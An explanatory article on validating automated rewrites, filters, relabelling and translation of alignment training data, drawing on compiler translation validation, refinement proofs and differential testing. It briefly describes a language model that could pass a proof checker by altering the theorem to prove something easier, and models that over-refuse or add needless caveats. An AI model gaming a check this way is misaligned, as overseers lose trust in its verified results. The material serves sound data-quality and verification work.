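# Checking That Automated Changes to Alignment Training Data Preserve What They Should

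## What gets changed in alignment data, and what is supposed to stay the same?

Developers use alignment training data to shape how an AI model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, admits what it does not know, and declines dangerous requests. People write some of this data by hand. Programs and language models produce or edit much of the rest, because the datasets contain millions of items, too many for any team to go through one at a time. Each automated step is supposed to leave something unchanged. A math problem translated into Polish should keep the same answer, and a safety warning rewritten in a friendlier tone should still warn of the same danger. Errors in what should have been preserved are hard to notice when the text is fluent, and a model trained on that text still learns from them.

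### How a model learns from the data

A language model starts as a base model, a network trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It does not answer questions in any useful sense. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, describes a base model that responds to a quiz question with another one, about the capital of Italy, because quiz questions usually follow one another in text.

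Fine-tuning means training the network further on a smaller, more selective dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward can come from a program or from a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict human preferences from thousands of ranked comparisons (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and training data often contains such reasoning.

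### Four kinds of record

A record is one item of a dataset. The sample records here are invented.

An example response pairs a prompt with the reply the model should imitate. For example, a user asks for a message that would trick a friend into giving up a password, and the response declines and offers to help the user ask the friend openly. Fine-tuning datasets contain many of these. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon for turning a base model into an assistant, used 9.01 million, most of them about mathematics, code, tools and general chat.

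A reinforcement-learning task comes with a grader in place of a model reply. The prompt might be "Pens cost 3 euros each, and orders of ten or more get 2 euros off. What do twelve pens cost?" The record stores the reference answer, 34, and a small program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final number matches and 0 otherwise. Tasks without a single right answer can use a judge, a language model that checks whether a response meets a stated criterion, such as avoiding shellfish recipes for a user who mentioned an allergy earlier.

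A synthetic document is a text written by a language model, such as a magazine article about a hospital's scheduling assistant that finds an error in its own rota, reports it to the ward manager and waits. It has no prompt or reply, and the model being trained learns to predict the text, much as it did as a base model. Anthropic has trained its Claude models on stories and documents of roughly this sort, as *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes.

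Finally, a preference pair holds one prompt and two responses, with a label marking which is better. Suppose a user writes that the carbon monoxide alarm keeps chirping and asks whether to take the battery out and get some sleep. The chosen response explains that the battery is probably low, that the user should replace it before going to bed, and that the user should leave the house if the alarm sounds continuously. The rejected response is "Sure, just take it out." Developers use such pairs to train a reward model or to train the language model directly, most commonly with direct preference optimization (DPO).

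### What developers do to the records

A transformation is an automated step that rewrites, filters, relabels, reformats, translates or generates records. Pipelines usually chain several of them.

Developers rewrite responses for several reasons. One is to reduce forgetting, since fine-tuning a model on text it would be unlikely to write itself can damage abilities it already had. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked mathematics solutions. The model's average mathematics score rose from 18.9 to 21.8, but its average on general tests fell from 45.2 to 37.3. When a rewriter first put the solutions into wording closer to the model's own, the same training gave averages of 21.1 in mathematics and 43.2 on general tests. Another reason is to reduce fabrication, since imitating answers beyond its knowledge encourages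 a model to make things up. One rewriting method in *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) keeps a claim only if the base model can consistently recall it.

In *OAT-Rephrase*, Long, Hu and colleagues (2025) told a language model to rephrase parts of classification questions while preserving their meaning and logical role. The model frequently included the correct answer in the rephrased sentence. Such a sentence looks fine when read alone, but it lets a student model (the model trained on the data) copy the answer instead of working it out.

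Filtering deletes records. Chang and colleagues kept a reasoning problem only if a strong existing model solved it at least once, which is some evidence that the problem has a solution, and dropped problems that their own model already solved more than 80% of the time. They also removed some of the conversations that call for a refusal, to keep the finished model from refusing too often. That is probably sensible, but a harsher version of the same filter would remove the examples from which a model learns to refuse at all, even though every remaining record would be intact. Some filters are very narrow, such as one recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) that removes chosen responses that mention a date cutoff.

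Relabelling keeps the text and changes the label attached to it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. They then recovered more pairs from the discarded pool by swapping chosen and rejected. A reward model trained with the swapped pairs averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, against 85.8 without them, so many of the old labels were presumably backwards. But swapping a correctly labelled pair trains the model on the opposite of what the annotator meant. It also matters who does the checking. In a smaller experiment by the same team, cleaning by language models alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, and cleaning by human annotators improved it by 2.3.

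Reformatting changes the layout, such as field names, the order of messages, or the tags that show where reasoning begins and ends. Chang and colleagues converted 17 public datasets to one layout. Their scripts also repaired malformed tags, cut the reasoning out of earlier turns, and marked which messages the model should learn to imitate. If a script shifts those marks by one message, the model learns to imitate the user, even though the text of the dataset still looks correct.

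Developers translate alignment data into languages that have little of their own. Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *EuroAlpaca*, show how a good translation can ruin a record. For example, when an exercise asks the model to correct a grammatical error, the translation system can fix the error itself, leaving nothing to correct. Translation can also break rhymes, change word counts, and alter fixed labels that a checking program expects verbatim. Their pipeline classed 54% of 51,760 English records as safe to translate whole. Another 24.6% needed at least one field left in English, and for the remaining 21.4% a language model had to write a new, equivalent task in the target language.

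They then fine-tuned four small models in each of 50 European languages and regional varieties. Translating every field uniformly made the models' answers more similar to reference texts, but it cut their accuracy by 29.8% on instructions that a program can check, relative to the same models without the extra training. The version built to preserve each task raised accuracy by 12.9%. That gap may not come entirely from preserving the task, since a stronger language model wrote or edited the better version, while a plain translation system produced the other. But the drop below the starting point is hard to explain unless the translated records did harm.

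A translation model may soften harmful requests or refuse to translate them. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) deals with the same difficulty in test questions rather than training data. In 1.2% of the audited translations, the content was still in English even though it had passed every structural check.

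Generation makes new records. Developers use it because human writing is slow and expensive. The data for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models, includes synthetic examples with long reasoning traces. A generated record may have no original to compare it with, only the instructions that produced it. Chang and colleagues had a teacher model (one that writes training data) compose requests with two to six constraints each, such as three paragraphs of under 40 words apiece, and write a short program to check each constraint. If a checking program miscounts words, it will reward the wrong responses throughout training.

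### Records, datasets and models

A record-level property is true of one record, such as having a correct reference answer or a chosen response that is better than the rejected one. A dataset-level property is true of the whole collection, such as the share of refusals, the variety of wording, or the absence of questions from the tests that will later measure the model. Chang and colleagues removed 4,187 records, including borderline cases, to keep such test questions out. A model-level property is true of the model trained on the data, such as warning users about real dangers or retaining earlier knowledge.

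Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. Removing some refusals changes the dataset but leaves each remaining record the same. The model trained on the mathematics solutions that Wang and colleagues started from would have lost general ability even if every solution had been correct. Developers mostly care about the model, but checking it means training and testing it, usually alongside a second model trained on the old data. Comparing two records takes far less work. Much of the difficulty comes from trying to draw conclusions about the model by comparing records.

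### One pair through one rewrite

In the carbon monoxide alarm example, the developer notices that chosen responses in the dataset are nearly always longer than rejected ones and worries that the model will learn to be long-winded instead of careful. So the developer instructs a language model to turn every response into two friendly sentences and change nothing else. Both the original pair and the outcome below are invented.

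| Label | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | A short chirp every minute or so usually means the battery is low. Put a new one in before you go to sleep, because without a battery the alarm cannot detect gas. If it ever sounds continuously, leave the house and call for help. | That chirp is maddening, and it usually just means the battery is low. Take it out, get some sleep and pick up a new one next time you're at the shops! |
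| Rejected | Sure, just take it out. | Sure, take it out if the noise is keeping you up! Just put a fresh one in before you go to sleep, so the alarm can still detect gas. |

The rejected response is now the better one, but it is still labeled as rejected. The rewriter had to cut something from the long response and cut the warning, and it filled out the short response with sensible advice. Both responses are still about the alarm and its battery, each has two sentences, the file loads without errors, and the difference in length has shrunk as the developer hoped. But the rewrite changed how the two responses compare, which is a record-level property, so a check that looks only at topic or format will miss the error.

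The pressure that reversed this pair acts on every pair with a careful long answer and a careless short one, so the errors would tend to favor the careless answer. One reversed pair among millions would hardly matter, but a model trained on enough of them could come to prefer the careless advice.

Real pipelines do change the responses within preference pairs. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) used GPT-4o to write a new chosen response wherever the old one scored poorly or scored almost the same as the rejected one. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) describes pairs in which the rejected response left a real user dissatisfied and the chosen response is a model's rewrite of it.

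### Change this and nothing else

Most transformations are meant to change something, and some must change one thing in order to keep another. A rhyming exercise translated into Finnish, for example, needs new words to remain a rhyming exercise. Checking whether a transformation kept everything the same is therefore the wrong test. Sant and colleagues write that literal equivalence of every field is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for keeping the task valid.

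In practice, a change to alignment data must give the target property its new value and leave each property on a protected list as it was. The usual requirement, "change this and nothing else", can't be met literally, because a friendlier tone means different words. For the alarm pair, the targets are length and tone. Whoever writes the protected list has to think to include the advice in each response and the order of the two responses.

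Language models do not reliably leave the rest of a text alone, even when explicitly told to change only one feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o make such rewrites to learn which features of a response reward models react to. One test used film reviews that began with a vowel and contained planted typos. Asked for a version that began with a consonant, GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 and stayed there when a second rewrite restored the opening vowel, which suggests that the gain came from the spelling and not the first letter. Unrequested changes like these could also damage training data. In pairs like those of *ThoughtTrace*, every chosen response has been rewritten and no rejected one has. Anything the rewriter does habitually, such as tidying the formatting, will then separate chosen from rejected responses across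 the whole dataset, and the model may learn to produce tidy formatting instead of the intended improvement.

Some developers already compare each rewrite with its source. Wang and colleagues check the final answer with a program and the reasoning with a judge, and keep the original solution if either check fails. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a similar fallback. Long and colleagues use only a judge, which they accept once it agrees with human labels on at least 90% of 40 test pairs, so a judge that disagrees with the labels on four pairs would still pass. Compiler engineers also check each output against its input, a practice they call translation validation, and can often support the comparison with a proof. For alignment data, it is much less clear which protected properties can be checked, how, and with how much certainty.

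## How do compiler engineers check a transformation they do not trust?

A compiler translates a program from the language people write, such as C, into instructions that a processor can run. Most compilers also optimize, which means replacing parts of the program with faster parts that should do the same job. They optimize in a series of steps called passes, mostly on an intermediate representation, a language simpler than C but not yet tied to one processor. A faulty pass may crash the compiler, which is easy to notice, or it may miscompile the program, which means the compiler finishes without reporting an error but the result computes something else. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) reports that existing studies of GCC and LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers, found the optimization phase more error-prone than other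 passes. Le, Afshari and Su point out in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014) that programmers tend to suspect the compiler last because the popular ones are generally reliable.

### Halving a negative number

Processors can shift a number faster than they can divide it. A shift moves the number's binary digits one place to the right and drops the last one. This halves the number, just as dropping the last digit of a decimal number divides it by ten. An optimizer might therefore replace every x / 2 with a shift.

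For unsigned (never negative) numbers of eight binary digits, the shift and integer division by 2 give the same result for all 256 possible values. For example, 7 is 00000111, and the shift gives 00000011, which is 3. Integer division drops the remainder, so 7 / 2 is also 3.

If the numbers are signed, the processor stores −1 as 11111111. A signed shift fills the gap on the left with a copy of the old leftmost digit to keep negative numbers negative, so the result is again 11111111, or −1. But C rounds division toward zero, so −1 / 2 should be 0.

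| x | x / 2 in C | x shifted right by one place |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| −6 | −3 | −3 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −7 | −3 | −4 |

The shift and the division give different answers only for odd negative numbers, which make up a quarter of the signed 8-bit values. A program that only halves file sizes could run correctly for years, because file sizes are never negative. Adding 1 to negative numbers before the shift corrects the error. For example, −1 becomes 0, which the shift leaves at 0, and −7 becomes −6, which the shift turns into −3.

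Lopes and Regehr, two developers of a checking tool for LLVM, write in *Alive2 Part 1* that a unit test for this kind of optimization might only look for a shift instruction in the output. Such a test would miss the fault, because the faulty and repaired versions both contain one.

### Refinement instead of equality

Requiring a compiled program to behave exactly like its source is too strict, as Leroy (2009) explains in *A formally verified compiler back-end*. The C standard leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so one source program can have several permitted behaviors, and the compiler picks one. Other operations, such as division by zero, have undefined behavior, which means that the language allows any result. If a program divides by a number that could be zero and never uses the result, deleting the division is a sensible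 optimization, even though the new program no longer fails where the old one might have.

Engineers therefore ask for refinement, which means that the compiled program may show only behavior that its source allowed. Leroy writes S ⇓ B for "program S can run with behavior B". A compiled program C refines its source S if, for every B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B. To permit deletions like the one above, Leroy requires this only when the source is safe, meaning it can never reach an undefined operation.

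Refinement works in only one direction. In an example from Lopes and Regehr, the source function returns x divided by y, and the optimized function does the same except that it returns 8888 when y is zero. This is a legitimate refinement because the source leaves division by zero undefined. Changing the second function back into the first would be a bug, because it would replace a defined result with undefined behavior.

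Leroy also discusses a looser standard, preserving a specification. A compiled program that prints 11 where the source prints 7 still meets the specification "print a prime number", although refinement fails. This standard gives the optimizer more freedom, but it ties the proof to one application's specification, and changing that specification can mean redoing the proof.

### One proof in advance, or one check per run

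The most thorough strategy is to prove the compiler correct once, for every program it could receive. Leroy's CompCert compiles a large subset of C into assembly code for PowerPC processors. Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, has verified CompCert's proof of correctness. The theorem rules out silently wrong code, but it doesn't guarantee that the compiler will produce any code, so a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it.

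Proving a compiler correct takes years of work, and even a minor revision of the compiler means redoing part of the proof. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman argued in *Translation Validation* (1998) that this tends to freeze a compiler's design. They proposed translation validation, which checks each output of the compiler against its input instead of proving the compiler itself correct. Their validator checked the output of a compiler that translates SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to signals, into C. One step of a SIGNAL program becomes a sequence of C statements, so the validator compares the two programs' variables only at the end of that sequence. An analyzer produces either a proof that the C code refines the source or a counterexample, a scenario in which the two behave differently. A much simpler program then checks the proof, so engineers have to trust the checker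 but not the analyzer.

In 2000 George Necula presented a validator for a C compiler that automatically inferred which parts of the program before and after a transformation correspond. Ruffy, Wang and Sivaraman (2020) note in *Gauntlet* that such techniques are not always precise and occasionally raise false alarms.

The best-known current validator is Alive2, which Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) built for LLVM's intermediate representation. It translates the versions of a function before and after a pass into logical formulas. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, then searches for an input on which the optimized function breaks refinement. In the halving example, it would look for an x for which x / 2 differs from the shifted x, such as −1. No such x exists for the unsigned version, and the solver can prove this without trying the values one at a time.

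Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 over LLVM's own unit tests, which seldom fail. They found 121 violations of refinement, although 15 came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests meant to fail. They reported 47 bugs to the LLVM developers, and the two groups had fixed 28 of them by publication. One faulty pass regrouped a + b + c + d as (a + c) + (b + d). In signed 8-bit arithmetic, where the maximum is 127, the sum 100 − 100 + 100 − 100 stays in range when added from left to right, but the regrouped version starts with 100 + 100 and overflows.

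Some violations had no agreed right answer. The English-language specification of LLVM's language was vague about how one common instruction treats ill-defined values. It had at least five possible readings, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. The developers had to agree on what the instruction meant before anyone could fix the code.

### Certificates, and what to do when a check fails

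In credible compilation, which Leroy presents as an extreme form of translation validation, the compiler attaches to each compiled program a full proof that it preserves the source program's behavior. The validator then only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. Such a proof is called a certificate, and a sound checker will reject a false one no matter who wrote it. A related method, proof-carrying code, certifies that the compiled program has some stated property, such as never accessing forbidden memory, without comparing it to the source.

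These methods move trust from the compiler to the validator or checker, which can also have bugs. While working on Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could make its underlying solver give wrong answers.

Leroy's remedy is to prove the validator. Write Validate(S, C) for a program that compares source S with output C and returns true or false. The validator is verified if someone has proved that "true" always means that C preserves S. An engineer can then wrap it around an optimizer that nobody has proved anything about:

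- If Validate(S, C) is true, use C.
- If it is false, throw C away and keep S.

Leroy proves that the combination of optimizer and validator is as trustworthy as a compiler verified from the start, however bad the optimizer is. At worst, the program comes out slower than it could have been. When validation fails, the compiler can keep the source only if source and output are in the same language, as they usually are in optimization. Otherwise it has to stop with an error. Using a validator saves work when it is smaller and simpler than the optimizer.

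The mathematics rewriting by Wang, Liu and colleagues uses the same fallback, but part of its validator is a language-model judge, and nobody has proved that the rewrites it approves have any particular property. Leroy's guarantee therefore does not apply to this method.

The fallback can also discard many correct changes. When Lopes and colleagues compiled SQLite, a database engine, optimization produced about 12,200 pairs of original and changed functions. Alive2 validated 2,314 pairs and found 38 violations. It ran out of time on 2,102 and out of memory on 100, and another 7,543 used unsupported features. A compiler that kept the source whenever validation did not succeed would have undone about four in five of those changes, nearly all of them probably correct.

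### Testing compilers against each other

Testing doesn't require a proof, but it requires the right answer for each test. That answer is hard to find for a complicated program, and harder for a randomly generated one. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, avoids this problem by running the same test on several comparable systems. If three compilers translate the same program and the compiled versions print different numbers, at least one compiler is probably wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct number in advance.

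When compilers produce different results from the same C program, at least one of them is probably wrong, but not certainly, because the C standard allows some differences. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid 191 kinds of undefined behavior and whose results must not depend on any of 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves to the compiler. Each program prints a checksum of its variables, and a compiler is suspect if its result differs from the majority's. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues report more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. For example, one version of GCC miscompiled a comparison so that 1 tested as greater than 255.

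A majority vote fails if the compilers share a mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, which they attribute to the compilers' different intermediate representations. But they would not have noticed a mistake that every compiler made.

Le and colleagues found a way to test a single compiler. They run a program P on a chosen set of inputs I, record which lines never execute, and delete some of those lines. The new program Q is equivalent to P modulo I, which means that Q(i) = P(i) for every i in I, although the two may differ on other inputs. The compiler must produce correct code for both, so if the compiled programs give different results on any input in I, the compiler has a bug. One of the original programs, a test that every compiler they tried had passed, contained ten checks that would abort the program if a value were wrong.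 None of the checks ever failed, so their tool could remove the abort from five of them without changing the program's results on those inputs. This made the function short enough for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, to copy it into the place that called it, and two optimizations then interfered with each other and produced wrong code. In eleven months, the method uncovered 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, most of them miscompilations.

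Differential testing, which also suits rewritten code in a dataset, covers only the inputs that someone tries. CompCert, a compiler with parts that are proved correct, gives some idea of how much a proof adds. Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which had no proof at the time. It also sometimes generated invalid instructions, because its formal description of the PowerPC omitted a limit on the size of a number. In the proved parts, they found none of the optimization bugs that turned up in every other compiler they tested. After about six years of processor time, they could no longer find any wrong-code bugs in the version then under development. Le and colleagues had the same experience with the proved parts. The contrast is striking even though CompCert performs fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM and so had less to get wrong.

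### Loops, timeouts and false alarms

No program can decide, for every pair of programs in a language like C, whether they are equivalent, so a validator needs a rule for when it cannot tell. Leroy's validators reject the change in those cases, which means they reject some correct changes but never let an unproved one through. Lopes and colleagues wanted LLVM developers to use Alive2, so they aimed for no false alarms and accepted that it would miss some incorrect changes.

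Loops cause much of the difficulty, since a loop may run any number of times. Alive2 unrolls a loop by copying its body a fixed number of times, and checks only the executions that fit within that number of iterations. Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 publicly reported bugs that they had not found themselves, and it caught 29. Five of the misses came from a simplifying assumption about memory, one involved an infinite loop, and one would have shown up only after about 65,000 iterations.

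Proving a transformation correct for any number of loop iterations requires a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every iteration, and a person usually has to supply it. Ruffy and colleagues cite Crellvm, a validator that needs several hundred lines of handwritten proof-generating code for each compiler pass. They also write that translation validation is unlikely to be used for routinely testing compilers for general-purpose languages, because it typically raises more false alarms than compiler developers will tolerate. Even genuine bugs can be unwelcome if a machine finds them faster than people can fix them, and McKeeman quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time."

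Equivalence is easier to check in a simpler language. Ruffy and colleagues worked on P4, a language for programming network switches that has no pointers or unbounded loops. Equivalence of P4 programs is decidable, and their validator needs no manual work for each pass. Together with random program generation and another form of testing, it found 96 bugs, 34 of them miscompilations. The official P4 compiler project now runs it routinely.

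Every validator also needs an exact definition of what programs in both languages mean. If the source language has no usable definition, the blog post *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild* suggests comparing compiled versions of the same source, such as unoptimized code from Clang and optimized code from GCC. This should catch most bugs, because several compilers rarely miscompile the same program, but checking machine code for equivalence is hard.

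### Compiler records and language models

A validator given only the original and optimized programs has to reconstruct what the optimizer did. Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel warned in *Translation Validation for Synchronous Languages* that this gets harder as optimizers improve. Zhang (2026) described using the compiler's records of its changes to validate LLVM passes in the talk *Compiler-assisted Translation Validation*. Lopes and colleagues observe that the hints earlier tools took from the compiler did not have to be correct, because the validator checked them.

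Language models can supply hints too, or they can supply verdicts. Wang and Xie (2024), in *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models*, asked for verdicts in cases that Alive2 could not settle. On a test set with equal numbers of sound and unsound changes, their best fine-tuned model was right up to 88% of the time. When it predicted certain kinds of fault, another program searched for a counterexample, which would prove the fault. When it predicted that a change was sound, the only evidence was the model's accuracy on earlier cases.

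In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the proof instead. Their system, Trivet, uses an ordinary program to state the theorem and fill in the routine steps, and GPT-5.5 must complete the rest. Lean, a proof checker like Coq, then checks the proof. Trivet accepts a proof only if it has no gaps, uses only standard axioms, and leaves the theorem and both programs unchanged. Without the last condition, the model could succeed by proving something easier.

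One of their cases replaces a loop with a single division. The loop starts with x equal to n / a, rounded down, and a counter q at 0. It subtracts b from x and adds 1 to q until x is smaller than b, and then returns q. The optimized version returns n / (a × b). With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the loop starts at 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, and 100 / 12 rounded down is also 8. The model had to find the invariant, which is essentially

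q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each subtraction raises q by one and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by one, so the sum never changes. When the loop ends, ⌊x / b⌋ is 0 and q is the answer. The argument holds for any number of iterations, which unrolling can't show.

Trivet proved all 74 valid changes in its test set and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Of 30 valid changes without loops that Alive2 could also attempt, it proved 20 within two hours. Liao and colleagues picked half of those 30 because such cases are hard for Alive2, so the gap does not reflect ordinary use. On the other half, Alive2 took under a second per change, while Trivet typically took about eight minutes. Trivet also handles only integer instructions, simple functions and one restricted form of loop.

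The same approach works on larger programs. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had language-model agents prove that 35 real smart contracts (programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain) refine readable specifications of what they do. For the nine contracts they tracked in detail, each proof took the agents 6 to 35 hours of work, and four of the proofs needed no human input after the first prompt. Repairing a proof after a change to the source took under two hours, compared with 18 for the original.

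The proofs cover only what the specifications describe. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou left out the events that a contract logs for outside programs to read, so a compiler bug that changed only those logs would pass the check.

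## How much of the compiler method carries over to training data?

To validate a compiled program, an engineer needs the source program, the compiled program, a definition of what they mean, and a relation that must hold between them. Alignment data has a counterpart for each. The compiler papers cover only programs, so applying their methods to data is an analogy.

| In a compiler | In alignment data |
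|---|---|
| Source program | Original record |
| Compiled program | New record |
| Definition of what programs mean | Definition of the property to preserve, such as "the stored answer is correct" |
| Refinement | The relation the developer requires between the two records |
| Validator | A program or judge that compares the two records |

### Writing the requirement down

Call the original record d and the new one d′. The requirement is a relation R(d, d′), which is true when d′ is an acceptable replacement for d. It has two parts:

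- What must stay fixed: p(d′) = p(d) for every property p on the protected list.
- What may change: the other properties, within limits that the developer sets.

Some compiler research divides the requirement in the same way. *Proving Acceptability Properties of Relaxed Nondeterministic Approximate Programs* (Carbin, Kim and colleagues, 2012) studies programs that give up some accuracy to run faster, for instance by skipping some iterations of a loop. The programmer writes a "relax" statement, which lists the variables that may take new values and limits those values, and a "relate" statement, which sets a condition linking the original program to the changed one, such as x having the same value in both. The paper distinguishes these relational conditions from unary ones, which involve only one of the programs. The faulty rewrite of the carbon monoxide alarm pair met the unary condition "two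 sentences long". Catching the fault takes a relational condition, such as "gives the same advice as before".

A prompt in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) contains both parts of R. Under this prompt, a language model must make Chinese translations of multiple-choice test questions read less like translated English while keeping the meaning, answer key, order of the choices, difficulty and technical terms. A second model scored each rewrite on six points, including whether it changed too much, and passed all 119. But the study's corrected procedure also removes any answer letter left at the start of a rewritten choice, a fault that none of the six scores covers.

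### A different R for each transformation

Engineers who transform software designs, the formal descriptions from which programs can generate code, also found that one requirement does not suit every step. In their draft catalog, Amrani, Dingel and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a Model Transformation Intent Catalog*, say that a translation should preserve a design's meaning, for example, while a refinement should add information. A similar list for alignment data might look like this:

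| Transformation | What must stay fixed | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Every record that remains, character for character | Which records remain |
| Reformat | The text, its order, who is speaking, and which messages the model should imitate | Field names, tags and layout |
| Relabel | The prompt and responses | The label |
| Rewrite | The label or reference answer, which must still be correct | Wording, length or tone, as instructed |
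| Translate | The task, its answer, and which response is better | The language, and any details that must change to keep the task the same |
| Generate | Nothing, because there is no source record | Anything that the written specification allows |

A filter is allowed only to delete records, so the filtered dataset D′ must be a subset of the original dataset D (D′ ⊆ D). A short program can check this exactly. The check ensures that any property every record had by itself before filtering still holds for every record that remains, but it can miss damage to the dataset as a whole. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) prove a similar result in *Hyperproperties* for computer systems, which they treat as sets of possible executions. Removing executions never breaks a property that each execution has by itself, but it can break a property of the set. In their example, a system unpredictably outputs 0,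 1 or the value of a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that keeps only the executions that output the secret bit is a subset of the original, but its output reveals the secret.

Suppose the assistant answers ordinary questions about doses of medicine in 50 records and declines to help with an overdose in another 50. Deleting the first 50 leaves only correct records, but now every question about medicine gets a refusal. Some dataset-level properties, such as having no duplicates, survive any deletion because only an addition could break them. For the others, R needs a condition on the whole dataset, such as a minimum and maximum share of refusals. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* takes this approach with programs, stating requirements on the whole program so that every later step of development has to preserve them.

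A rewrite can make a stored label or answer wrong without changing it. *LGMT* (2026), which describes a method for testing how models reason, gives the example of the premise "My car has four wheels", which implies that the speaker owns a car. If a rewrite replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, that conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle could be a quadricycle. If a training record stored "yes" as the reference answer, the old and new answer fields would match, but training would reward a wrong answer. R therefore has to require that the stored answer is unchanged and that it is still correct for the new question. *LGMT* reduces the risk by rewriting a logical formula using laws that preserve its meaning and then translating the result into English, so only the translation can change the meaning.

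For translated problems with a definite answer, R can be just as concrete. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a project to build language models for Armenian, checks whether each translated mathematics or science problem still has the same answer. A preference pair has no such answer, so the check must instead be that the translation of the better response is still better than the translation of the other. Two good translations can fail this test. If the rejected response is worse only because its grammar is clumsy, a skilled translator will turn both responses into fluent Finnish, making them equally good and the preference label meaningless.

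A generated record has no source to compare it with, so a validator can check it only against a written specification, much as proof-carrying code is checked for a stated property using a proof supplied with it. Anything missing from the specification goes unchecked. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of tasks in which language models write code and prove that it meets a formal specification, found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions, either because a language model had lost part of the specification while translating it or because the human author had left something out. Specifications for alignment data can have the same gap. For example, the curt reply "No. Try a library." satisfies the specification "Declines the request and suggests an alternative in under 80 words."

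### Properties without a definition

Programming languages have standards that define what programs do. Where LLVM's standard was vague, the developers could agree on one reading and correct the code to match. Amrani and colleagues list preconditions for analyzing a software design by transforming it, including access to the design's intended meaning and a definition of the property of interest. Nobody has supplied a comparable definition of "helpful" or "in the spirit of the constitution" (the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should act).

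A long written specification does not remove the difficulty. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, and asked them to judge whether particular responses complied with it. The test scenarios forced a choice between two values. In one scenario, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Any two of the judges agreed about 70% of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles.

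The choice of voting rule therefore mattered a great deal. Zhang and colleagues looked at the scenarios on which five OpenAI models disagreed most and counted how often all five broke the specification. The rate was 9.7% by majority vote of the judges and 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. These scenarios were deliberately hard, and judges presumably agree more often about everyday requests.

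A validator has an easier task than those judges because it only has to compare two records, not rate how helpful each one is. People who disagree about whether the original alarm response was helpful enough can still agree that removing the warning made it worse. Developers can also replace a vague property with narrow ones, such as "tells the user to fit a new battery before going to bed". A judge can check narrow properties more reliably, but they then become the working definition of "helpful", and the validator won't detect the loss of anything they leave out.

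### The same record can teach different things

The meaning of a program is built from the meanings of its parts. In x / 2 + y, an optimizer can replace x / 2 with an equivalent calculation without looking at y, because the sum depends only on the two values. Other changes require more context. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, point out that swapping a + b for b + a is safe for numbers but not for text, which the plus sign joins in order, and that the code showing whether a and b are numbers or text may be in another file. Even then, the rules of the language determine whether the swap is safe.

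There are no comparable rules for predicting what a model will learn from a record, and the effect of one record depends on the others in the dataset. Suppose a rewriter adds "please check with your doctor" to the end of a response about headaches. The advice is sensible, and a validator would be right to accept it. If the rewriter does the same to all 10,000 health responses, every rewrite may pass, but the model will probably learn to add the sentence to every answer, including one about how many bones are in the hand.

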